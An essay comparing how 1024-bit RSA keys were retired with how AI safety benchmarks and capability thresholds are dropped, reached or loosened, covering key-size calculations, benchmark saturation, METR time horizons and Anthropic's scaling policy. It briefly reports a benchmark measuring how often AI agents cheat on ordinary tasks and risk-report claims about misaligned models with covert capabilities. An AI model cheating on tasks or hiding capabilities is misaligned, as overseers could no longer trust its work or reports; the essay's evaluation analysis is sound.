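# What the retirement of 1024-bit RSA keys suggests about retiring AI safety tests and thresholds

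## RSA keys, factoring and AI safety tests

RSA is a method of encryption that lets two people who have never met exchange a secret over a public network. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced it in 1977, and its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. For many years that number was usually 1024 binary digits long. In 2007 a research team factored a slightly longer number, but it was of an unusually easy kind. Standards bodies withdrew 1024-bit keys some years later, even though the keys in actual use remained unbroken. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar decision. They run tests to show that a model cannot yet do certain dangerous things, but models keep succeeding on easier versions of those things, and someone has to decide when an old test or limit is no longer reliable enough to use.

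### How an RSA key works

Older ciphers used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so sender and receiver had to agree on it beforehand. RSA uses two keys. The owner publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps the other secret for decrypting. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes how browsers routinely use such public keys to open secure web pages. The site sends its public key, which the browser uses to check the site's signature and to agree on a new secret key for the rest of the visit.

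A toy RSA key can be made from the primes 3 and 11. The owner publishes their product, 33, called the modulus, and an exponent, here 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner then raises 31 to the power of a private exponent, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original number.

The private exponent, 7, is calculated from the primes. Subtracting one from each prime and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. Multiplying the private exponent by the public exponent must give a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, and 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21. An eavesdropper sees the 33 and the 3 but not the 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can calculate the 20 and then the private key. Real systems add random padding and other precautions, but factoring the modulus still reveals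 the private key. Factoring 33 takes a second or two, but nobody has published a way to factor a modulus of about 617 digits, a usual size today, on an ordinary computer.

Nobody has proved that fast factoring is impossible. It is believed to be hard because many capable people have looked for a fast method for ordinary computers and have not found one. AI Frontiers points out that somebody could discover one tomorrow. Peter Shor worked out a fast method for quantum computers in 1994, long before there was one to run it on.

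Bit length is the number of binary digits in the modulus. In binary, 33 is 100001, so the toy key is a 6-bit key. A 1024-bit modulus has 308 or 309 decimal digits and is normally the product of two primes of about 154 digits each. The work of factoring grows much faster than the bit length. NTT, the Japanese company whose machines did most of the 2007 calculation, stressed in its announcement that even a few extra bits add a great deal of computation.

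How much they add is something mathematicians can estimate. The fastest published family of methods for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. Aoki, Franke and colleagues, in *A kilobit special number field sieve factorization*, the report of the 2007 result, give a rough growth rate for its running time on a modulus of b bits:

T(b) = exp(1.923 × (ln 2^b)^(1/3) × (ln ln 2^b)^(2/3))

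According to the formula, the work rises by a factor of about 6,000 between 512 and 768 bits, and by another factor of about 1,200 between 768 and 1024. The formula leaves out a correction term, and it describes one family of algorithms, so a better algorithm would make it obsolete. But a researcher can use it to estimate how much harder the next size will be before committing any resources.

The formula applies to an ordinary modulus, and some numbers of the same length are much easier to factor. A special-form number such as 2^1039 − 1 can be written as a short algebraic expression, and a special version of the number field sieve uses that expression to keep the intermediate numbers smaller. A modulus made from two randomly chosen primes has no such expression, so factoring it requires the general version, which is far slower at equal length. Aoki and colleagues, whose 2007 target was 2^1039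 − 1, put the gap at several orders of magnitude. They judged that even a 768-bit RSA modulus would be substantially harder to factor than a 1024-bit special-form number. Readers therefore can't infer much about the security of RSA keys from the length of a factored number alone.

### Benchmarks, saturation and thresholds

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure an AI model's skill or behaviour. The testing company Gray Swan runs one that measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, cheat to finish ordinary work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 20 models on this test, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

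*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a benchmark that belongs to both fields, tests whether language models can break cryptographic schemes. It counts a scheme as broken only if the model's attack works again on fresh random inputs. Its 191 tasks come mainly from competitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held to choose new standards. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, reproduces the main results for five leading models, which each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had a known practical break. Among schemes with no known practical break, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength and between 24 and 61 of the scaled-down variants. The benchmark has separate scores for full-strength and scaled-down schemes, much as factoring researchers keep separate records for ordinary moduli and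 the easier special-form numbers.

A benchmark is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them or rule anything out. Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, became saturated in about two years. These are hacking puzzles that involve finding a hidden piece of text in a deliberately weak system. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, Anthropic reported that it solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, up from about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. *Section 3*, hugobowne's public notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives later results. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges, allowing one attempt at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100%. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative about its most capable models.

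Cybench is an easy call. For less obvious cases, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a formula. They take the scores of the top five models and ask whether the gap between first and fifth is large compared with the noise in the measurement:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores as fractions, and m is an "effective" number of questions, which the paper sets to the square root of the actual number. An index near 1 means the leading models are indistinguishable. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model gets 92% and the fifth gets 88%. Then m is 20, R is about 0.42 and the index is about 0.84, which the paper classes as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 were classed as saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones.

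Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results, but this is a judgement call that affects how benchmarks are classified. If m is 400 in the example above, the index drops to about 0.03, and the same test with the same scores counts as having low saturation. They report that using the full number of questions barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class. Their index seems good for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but much less good for deciding when to retire one.

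The index also measures something slightly different from what a safety test is for. If every model scores close to zero on a test of bioweapons knowledge, the test cannot rank them and the index may be high, but those scores are the most reassuring result the test can give. The paper uses "stagnated" only for benchmarks on which the leading models bunch together below the ceiling, not at it, but says the two conditions are often hard to tell apart in practice. For safety purposes, the problem arises at the top of the scale, where a high score doesn't show how much more the model could do.

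A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), who works at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes company policies built from such thresholds as sets of conditional red lines. If a model reaches a given ability, the company must have a given level of security or safety in place. Anthropic, for instance, has a "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. In Anthropic's test of running influence campaigns, a variant of its model Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored within the range that the company associates with that threshold. Anthropic noted that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated. If it is saturated, it cannot show how far into that range the model has gone.

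### What the two fields share, and where they part

Key lengths and safety tests both depend on claims about what cannot yet be done. A 1024-bit key protects a message as long as nobody can factor the modulus. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how AI companies have relied on the argument that a model must be safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. A claim that a model cannot do such things, backed by tests, is a rule-out claim. Lawrence Chan of METR told the magazine that the companies implicitly use low benchmark scores to justify safety.

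The evidence that an RSA key is secure, or that an AI model is safe, is a record of failed attempts. People tried to factor large moduli and could not, and evaluators gave the model dangerous tasks that it did not complete. This evidence is real, but it weakens over time because people and machines get better at such attempts while the key or the test stays the same. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) makes this point about cryptography. It examines whether the assumptions behind existing schemes stay credible as AI improves the search for attacks, and concludes that confidence built up over years of failed attempts needs continual reassessment.

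Key lengths differ from AI benchmarks mainly in having a theory of difficulty behind them. A team that has factored a 768-bit modulus can use that theory to estimate how much computation a 1024-bit one would take. A benchmark is only a sample of tasks that somebody chose. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. One can predict a similar score on further questions from the same set. But real attackers do not take their tasks from the set, and a model may do much better in the world, where it is free to try approaches the evaluators never considered. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and evaluators cannot tell from it how much higher the true ability is.

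The scale of benchmark scores is a related problem. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that benchmark designers rarely have a principled rationale for choosing and grading tasks, so a ten-point gain on one part of the scale may represent far more progress than the same gain on another. No equivalent of T(b) converts a score of 100% on 35 hacking puzzles into an estimate of the effort needed to break into a well-defended bank.

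This contrast has limits. The theory behind key lengths covers only known algorithms, and new attacks have badly surprised cryptographers. AI Frontiers gives the example of SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had passed NIST's initial tests, but in 2022 researchers broke it in an hour on a standard PC. Some AI measurements also have natural units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raises fewer objections to METR's "time horizons", which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, and to experiments that measure how much faster people work with AI help. These measures are harder to obtain but come closer to what bit length gives a cryptographer.

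### Earlier comparisons

Several people have already compared cryptography with AI evaluation. In a set of slides, Carlini (2021) borrowed a comparison from a talk by Evans about what counts as a break. Cryptographers design for an attacker's chance of success of 2^−128 and call a scheme broken if the chance rises to 2^−127, even though the attack would still almost never work. Machine learning researchers designed for a chance of one half and called a defence broken when the attack worked every time. Carlini concluded that machine learning was where cryptography had been before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s. The slides concern defences against deliberately doctored inputs, but the difference in strictness applies well enough to tests of dangerous ability.

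l3ragio, in *Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3*, picks a later date and likens AI evaluation to cryptography in the early 1980s, with plenty of techniques and no agreed definition of soundness. What the field lacks, on this view, is a theorem that bounds the probability of an adversary fooling a given test.

PostQuantum's *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* argues that AI developers have too much control over their own assessment, as software vendors did around 2001. It also praises the handling of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had seriously weakened the scheme in about 60 hours of work. The essay does not discuss when an AI benchmark should be retired in the same way.

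*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, and proposes a procedure for doing so. It draws on the withdrawal of datasets and the retraction of scientific papers, and does not mention cryptography. It also uses "deprecate" to mean that people should stop using a benchmark on current and future models, whereas a deprecated key length is still permitted for a limited time, at the user's own risk. None of these authors compares how cryptographers retire a key length with how AI evaluators retire a test, so the comparison here is new.

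## What a key length or a safety threshold is trusted to show

Anyone deciding whether to retire a standard should first write down the claim that people use it to support. For a key length, the claim is that no attacker with a given level of resources can break the key before a given date. The resources and the date both matter, because a key that would hold off a criminal gang for a week may be useless to a foreign ministry that has to keep its cables secret for thirty years.

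### The Lenstra–Verheul calculation

Around 2000, advice on key lengths was scattered across research papers and vendors' manuals, often with no stated assumptions. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) showed how to calculate a key length from four things the user specifies: how long the information has to stay secret, how hard an attack must be to count as infeasible, how fast attackers' computers improve, and how fast their mathematics improves.

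"Infeasible" is hard to define. Lenstra and Verheul used a yardstick that companies already had a view on, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. The user names the last year in which they would have trusted DES. The default is 1982, because DES was due for review every five years and so was presumably good enough for business until the first review. Lenstra and Verheul thought it a poor rule to call a key safe if breaking it takes a million times more work than breaking the largest key broken so far, partly because a million is arbitrary and partly because secret research is probably years ahead of published research.

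Finding a DES key by trial takes about 500,000 Mips years. A Mips year is what one VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from the late 1970s, can compute in a year. If that much work was out of reach in 1982, the number of Mips years out of reach in a later year y is:

W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10)

The formula includes 1.5 because computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, and 10 because attackers' budgets double every ten years. For 2002, it gives about 20 billion Mips years.

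Turning this into an RSA key length requires one real attack to scale up from. In August 1999 researchers had factored a 512-bit RSA modulus with less than 10,000 Mips years of work. Lenstra and Verheul scaled this up with the growth formula for the number field sieve, T(b) above. They also assumed that better mathematics would halve the cost of factoring every 18 months, roughly as it had since the 1970s, with no sudden breakthrough. A modulus of b bits is then long enough for year y if:

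T(b) / T(512) ≥ W(y) × 2^((y − 1999)/1.5) / 10,000

For 2002 the right-hand side is about 8 million, and the shortest modulus that satisfies the condition has 1028 bits, so a 1024-bit key comes within 4 bits of qualifying.

Lenstra and Verheul estimated that until 2002, a 1024-bit key should be about as hard to break, for the attackers of the day, as DES had been in 1982. They warned readers not to conclude that such keys would be safe only until 2002. The date depends on the choice of 1982 as the baseline. A firm that had been happy with DES until 1995 could use the table entry for about seven years earlier, which moves the date for a 1024-bit key from 2002 to about 2009. Measuring the attack in dollars instead of computation gives a date of about 2010, because cheap special-purpose chips can search for DES keys while factoring needs ordinary computers with plenty of memory. Lenstra and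 Verheul had little faith in that price conversion. Still, all three dates follow from the same mathematics, and people arguing in 2007 over whether 1024-bit keys were "still safe" could easily have meant different things.

### Bits of strength

NIST rates every kind of key on one scale, bits of strength. A scheme has n bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps, so each extra bit of strength doubles the attacker's work. In NIST's table, which Crypto++'s *Security Level* reproduces, a 1024-bit RSA modulus has about 80 bits of strength, a 2048-bit modulus 112 and a 3072-bit modulus 128. Going from 1024 to 2048 bits therefore multiplies the work by 2^32, or about four billion, which is close to the factor of about 2^30 that T(b) gives. Going from 2048 to 3072 bits multiplies it by only 2^16, or about 65,000.

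The common scale lets a standards body set one minimum for every scheme. According to AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025), NIST's May 2020 guidance no longer treats 80 bits as adequate. That rules out 1024-bit RSA and any other scheme of the same strength.

The figures are less precise than they look. Lenstra and Verheul's method rates a 1024-bit modulus at about 74 bits of security measured by computation and about 85 measured by cost, and that 11-bit gap is a factor of about two thousand. National agencies also recommend different key lengths, which Giry (2020) collects in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*. For 2026, NIST and the French agency ANSSI accept a 2048-bit modulus, the German agency BSI asks for 3000 bits, and Lenstra and Verheul's own table gives 2236. These bodies disagree about how much safety margin to require, but each can calculate how much margin the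 others have.

### What Anthropic's thresholds claim

AI companies' safety frameworks contain similar claims. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks built around capability thresholds, and the European Union has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Anthropic's framework is useful here because its changelog goes back to 2023 and gives the company's reasons for most changes. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

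One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It specifies a harm and an attacker, roughly someone with an undergraduate science degree, but no budget or date. A second weapons threshold, for novel agents, is closer to what Lenstra and Verheul did. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs, and suggests comparing the model with the best AI models of 2023. That makes 2023 a fixed year against which to judge later ones, a bit like 1982 in the DES comparison.

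The threshold for automated research and development (R&D) is defined with the most numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities overall and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The baseline is the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, so if better hardware and algorithms together normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by about 81 to meet the threshold.

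The safety margin used to be a number too. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a 6× buffer, measured in scaling, between a tested model and a threshold. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the figure. Under the May 2025 version, a model could keep the existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The 2026 version calls for a strong argument that the risk is low and gives no figure for the margin. Anthropic says the science of evaluation is too immature to support one, which seems right. But without a figure, two people can accept the same test results and disagree about whether the model is far enough away, with no agreed way to settle it.

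An early alert is a lower threshold, meant to be reached while there is still time to prepare. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic runs more tests and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards no longer apply automatically. The current policy has no separate alert below the automated R&D threshold, although Anthropic writes that adding earlier or more easily measured ones "may be sensible". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". These findings are consistent, because a useful alert is triggered while risk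 is still low.

Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has not fixed in advance the tests used to show that a model is below a threshold, because the company says its most accurate tests change too often. Instead, it assembles a case from several kinds of evidence. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument that misaligned models pose little risk has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. A benchmark may support one claim and be irrelevant to another, so anyone who wants to retire it has to find out which claims depended on it. Where tests are not enough, Anthropic relies on judgement. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult"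 and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Outsiders are also less able to check the answer. Lenstra and Verheul published every input, so a reader who disliked their defaults could put in others and get a new key length. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even with full access, METR found that much of this evidence had more than one plausible reading.

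Key lengths and safety thresholds also differ in how long their assurances are meant to last. A key length comes with a future year until which it is expected to be secure, sometimes twenty years away, and a careful user picks one that outlasts the secret. Anthropic's claims, including a finding that a model has not reached a threshold, describe its models on a given date, and it publishes a new risk report every three to six months.

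### METR's time horizon

Bits of strength are useful because they measure how much computation it takes to break a key, which one can compare with how much an attacker has. The closest AI measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

METR obtains it in stages. It has 228 tasks related to software, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Typically about four attempts by software engineers go into timing each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. Each AI model then attempts the tasks, and a program scores the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the statistics. In METR's original method, the chance p that a model succeeds at a task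 that takes a person t minutes follows a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

METR fits α and β separately for each model. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, so t = 2^(α/β).

By this measure, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra estimates that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's more recent *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months.

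The tasks were already becoming too easy for the best models in early 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR began adding longer ones. Even on the enlarged set, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra described the benchmark as nearly saturated. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*

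Doublings of the horizon can represent different gains in ability, unlike extra bits, which each represent a doubling of the work. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models, allowing for a curved relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size.

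The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

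Imprecision alone would not disqualify the time horizon as a measure. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans about three and a half doublings, which is narrower than the 11 bits, or doublings, between Lenstra and Verheul's two figures for a 1024-bit modulus. A bigger difficulty is that bits of strength measure how hard a key is to break, while a time horizon measures how capable a potential attacker is. NIST has a table of the strength of each key length. No accepted table gives the hours of expert work needed to develop a new pathogen or automate a research laboratory, so there is nothing to compare a 12-hour horizon with.

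The 50% success rate is also too lenient for a rule-out claim. Lenstra and Verheul considered attackers who do only part of the work. Searching 1% of the DES keys gives a 1% chance of finding the right one, while stopping a number field sieve early gives no chance of success. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time is worrying if the user can run it several hundred times and recognise a successful attempt. Nguyen and Fithian's definition allows any success rate, so METR could in principle publish a 1% horizon. For the leading models, this horizon would be much longer than the 50% one, and the estimate would depend on the longest tasks, of which METR has the fewest.

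The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included tasks requiring judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A software horizon is reasonable evidence about the automated R&D threshold, since much of that research is programming, but very weak evidence about biological weapons.

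The time horizon could help most in planning. If it doubles every four months, a set of tasks that extends to eight times the current horizon will last about a year before the best models succeed at half of even the longest ones. Evaluators can compare that with how long it would take to replace the test. Unlike NIST's table, though, the time horizon doesn't give them an estimate of how much protection is left.

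### Three meanings of "retiring"

Retiring an AI safety standard can mean dropping a test, declaring a threshold reached, or loosening a threshold, and each affects safety differently.

Dropping a test means no longer accepting it as support for a rule-out claim, as Anthropic did with Cybench for its most capable models. The threshold stays the same, but the company must find other evidence or give up the claim. Dropping the test adds caution only if the company does one of these. A company that drops a saturated benchmark and keeps claiming, without other evidence, that its model is below the threshold has one fewer check than before.

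Declaring a threshold reached means acting as though the model has the dangerous ability, whether or not a test has confirmed it. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its automated R&D threshold because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, places that model below the threshold, and that both statements can be true. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow this. Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic's obligations include getting an outside review of any risk report on that model with significant redactions.

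Loosening a threshold changes what counts as dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the automated R&D threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but something else kept the overall pace level or slowed it. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may well stay steady. That is a fair argument, but under the revised wording a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research and remain below the threshold for as long as something like a chip shortage held back its progress.

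Not every revision has gone in this direction. Anthropic added a threshold for AI R&D in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. Its February 2026 rewrite loosened the consequences of reaching a threshold, a change that readers would miss if they checked only whether the thresholds were still there. Anthropic turned measures it had promised to take into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

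Withdrawing a key length is like dropping an AI safety test and declaring a threshold reached at the same time. When NIST withdrew 1024-bit keys, it stopped accepting that length as evidence of adequate protection, and users had to move to something stronger. NIST's *SP 800-131A Revision 1* gives "algorithm breaks or the availability of more powerful computing techniques" as the reasons for planning such changes, and both are reasons to require stronger protection.

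Cryptography has an equivalent of loosening a threshold too. A user of Lenstra and Verheul's model can change the last year they trusted DES from 1982 to 1995 and gain about seven more years from a 1024-bit modulus, even though the attackers' machines and methods haven't changed. There can be good reasons to do this, and a badly drawn AI threshold may deserve to be redrawn, but loosening it requires evidence that the danger is smaller than people thought. A model's success on an easier version of a dangerous task suggests the danger is larger, so it can justify dropping a test or treating a threshold as reached, but not loosening one.

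## What the 2007 factorisation showed about 1024-bit keys

The Japanese telephone company NTT, the University of Bonn and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland factored 2^1039 − 1 together. Arjen Lenstra of EPFL, co-author of the key-length calculation above, organised the effort. The Mathematical Association of America (2007) reported that the computers finished on 6 March 2007, after 11 months. Aoki and colleagues presented the full paper at the Asiacrypt conference that December. The paper explains fairly precisely how much closer the result brought an attack on 1024-bit keys.

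### How the team factored the number

Mathematicians already knew one small factor of the 1039-bit number, 5,080,711. Dividing it out leaves a 307-digit (1017-bit) number, which is why news reports gave different lengths. The special version of the number field sieve cannot exploit a known factor, so the work was the same as for the full 1039 bits. The previous record for this version was 913 bits.

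The team wanted a number that only the sieve could factor in a reasonable time. Another method finds small factors quickly, so the team used it to screen candidates and dropped four that had prime factors of 47 to 64 digits. Screening 2^1039 − 1 on idle PCs at NTT took the equivalent of more than 125 years on one processor and found nothing. The usual figure of 100 years for the factorisation excludes this work.

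The sieve has two main stages, sieving and a matrix step, which *Massively parallel number crunching at EPFL* (Bos, Kaihara and colleagues, 2010) illustrates by factoring 143. The square of 17 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 143, and the square of 19 leaves 75. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 225, which is 15². So 143 divides (17 × 19)² − 15², which equals 308 × 338. The factor that 143 shares with 308 is 11, and the one it shares with 338 is 13. Sieving is the search for useful numbers like 17 and 19, called relations. The matrix step works out which relations to multiply together to get a square.

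Sieving for 2^1039 − 1 took about six months and produced 16.6 billion relations. NTT's machines found 84.1% of them, EPFL's 8.3% and Bonn's 7.6%. One 3 GHz Pentium D, a common desktop processor of the time, would have needed 95 years for the sieving, or 190 years using only one of its two cores. The team then spent less than a week removing duplicates and combining relations into a matrix with about 67 million rows and as many columns. Solving it took 69 days on clusters in Japan and Switzerland. The first three solutions the team tried gave only the trivial factorisation, and the fourth gave the two primes.

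These primes have 80 and 227 digits. The uneven split didn't make the job easy, a possibility raised by a commenter under Schneier's *307-Digit Number Factored* (2007). The sieve's running time depends on the size of the whole number, and Aoki and colleagues estimated that finding the 80-digit prime by the other method would have taken several thousand processor-years.

### Why the same effort would reach only 700 bits

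The sieve starts from a polynomial that equals the target number at some known value. With m = 2^173, the target 2^1039 − 1 equals 2m^6 − 1, whose only nonzero coefficients are 2 and −1. For an ordinary modulus of that length, some coefficients run to dozens of digits, so the sieve has to work with much larger numbers, and fewer of them split completely into small primes. This part of the team's speed therefore could not carry over to RSA keys.

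Aoki and colleagues estimated that the same effort could have factored an ordinary modulus of about 700 bits. NTT's *New World Record for "Integer Factorization"* (2007) gave the same figure on the day of the announcement. This is the most useful number from the work because it allows the special-case result to be compared with the ordinary moduli used in RSA keys.

The 700-bit estimate can be checked against the factorisation of an ordinary 663-bit modulus in 2005, the record at the time. Bos and colleagues reported in 2010 that the sieving for that modulus would take 55 years on a single core, and that the sieving for 2^1039 − 1 would take a century on a dual-core processor of the same speed, or about 200 core-years. The 2007 sieving was therefore about 3.6 times as much work. The growth formula T(b) predicts that a 700-bit modulus should be about 3.3 times as hard as a 663-bit one, so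 the estimate looks right. In terms of ordinary moduli, the 2007 team had raised the record by fewer than 40 bits.

A 1024-bit modulus was still much harder to factor, about 10,000 times as hard as a 700-bit one by T(b). In *On the Security of 1024-bit RSA and 160-bit Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, written in 2009 after the sieving for a 768-bit modulus was complete, Bos, Kaihara and colleagues estimated that a 1024-bit modulus would take at most 10,000 to 15,000 times the resources of the 2007 effort. They preferred practical measurements because they considered theoretical comparisons between the special and general versions unreliable. The published growth rates for the two versions would have given a multiple of nearly 60,000.

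In their 2007 paper, Aoki and colleagues stressed that nobody at the time could factor a 1024-bit RSA modulus with an effort like theirs. As far as they knew, even someone with "a few orders of magnitude" more resources could not do it.

### The bottleneck that moved

Access to a large cluster for the matrix step limited the size of the numbers that researchers could factor, even though sieving takes most of the computing time. On NTT's machines, the matrix step needed less than a fifth as much computing as the sieving. Any number of computers can sieve independently, anywhere in the world, but in the matrix step processors constantly need one another's results. At EPFL, increasing the number of cores from 64 to 144 made the calculation only about 50% faster, and the machines spent roughly two-thirds of the time communicating. Until 2007 researchers had to run the whole step on one cluster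 in one place, often for months.

The team got around this by using block Wiedemann instead of the usual algorithm, block Lanczos. Block Lanczos has to gather information from every processor after each round, while block Wiedemann lets a few clusters do most of the computation without contacting one another. The team ran it as four independent jobs, divided between NTT and EPFL. Sending the intermediate data between Japan and Switzerland took about half a day. Only a central stage, which took 8 hours on 64 cores, had to run at a single site.

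The team did not need to split the matrix to factor this number. NTT's cluster could have done the whole matrix step in 59 days under ideal conditions, ten fewer than it took. Bos and colleagues later wrote that the team could have handled the matrix in the old way but chose "a more challenging approach". Splitting the matrix was in effect a rehearsal for a larger modulus. The method does not depend on the form of the number, because an ordinary modulus produces the same kind of matrix, only bigger. The researchers later spread the matrix step for a 768-bit modulus over eight clusters in Switzerland, France and Japan.

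This gain had a limit. Aoki and colleagues thought they might use four times as many independent jobs on existing hardware, but the central stage would then take 16 times as long, or slightly more than five days. Using many more jobs than that would require a far bigger cluster for the central stage.

The new part of the result was easy to miss. In the mailing-list thread *307 digit number factored*, Korn (2007) suggested filing the news under "Moore's law continues to apply as expected", because the press article mentioned no new technique. Rose, who had heard Lenstra speak at a conference the night before, replied that this time was different because the big factoring groups had joined forces and had managed to divide the matrix step.

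### From 768 bits to 1024

Aoki and colleagues saw two major milestones on the way to factoring a 1024-bit RSA modulus: a special-form number of more than 1024 bits, which they had just factored, and an ordinary 768-bit modulus, which they were sure they could factor too. They expected the 768-bit factorisation to be a better guide than their own result to the difficulty of 1024 bits, because it would use the general version of the sieve on the kind of number people rely on.

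They used T(b) to compare the remaining steps. Factoring a 768-bit modulus takes about 6,100 times as much work as factoring a 512-bit one, and a 1024-bit modulus takes about 1,200 times as much again, or about 7.5 million times the work for 512 bits. The step from 768 to 1024 bits is therefore only about a fifth as large as the step from 512 to 768, even though both add 256 bits. The second step makes the modulus a third longer, compared with 50% for the first, and the difficulty grows more slowly than it would if every extra bit doubled the work.

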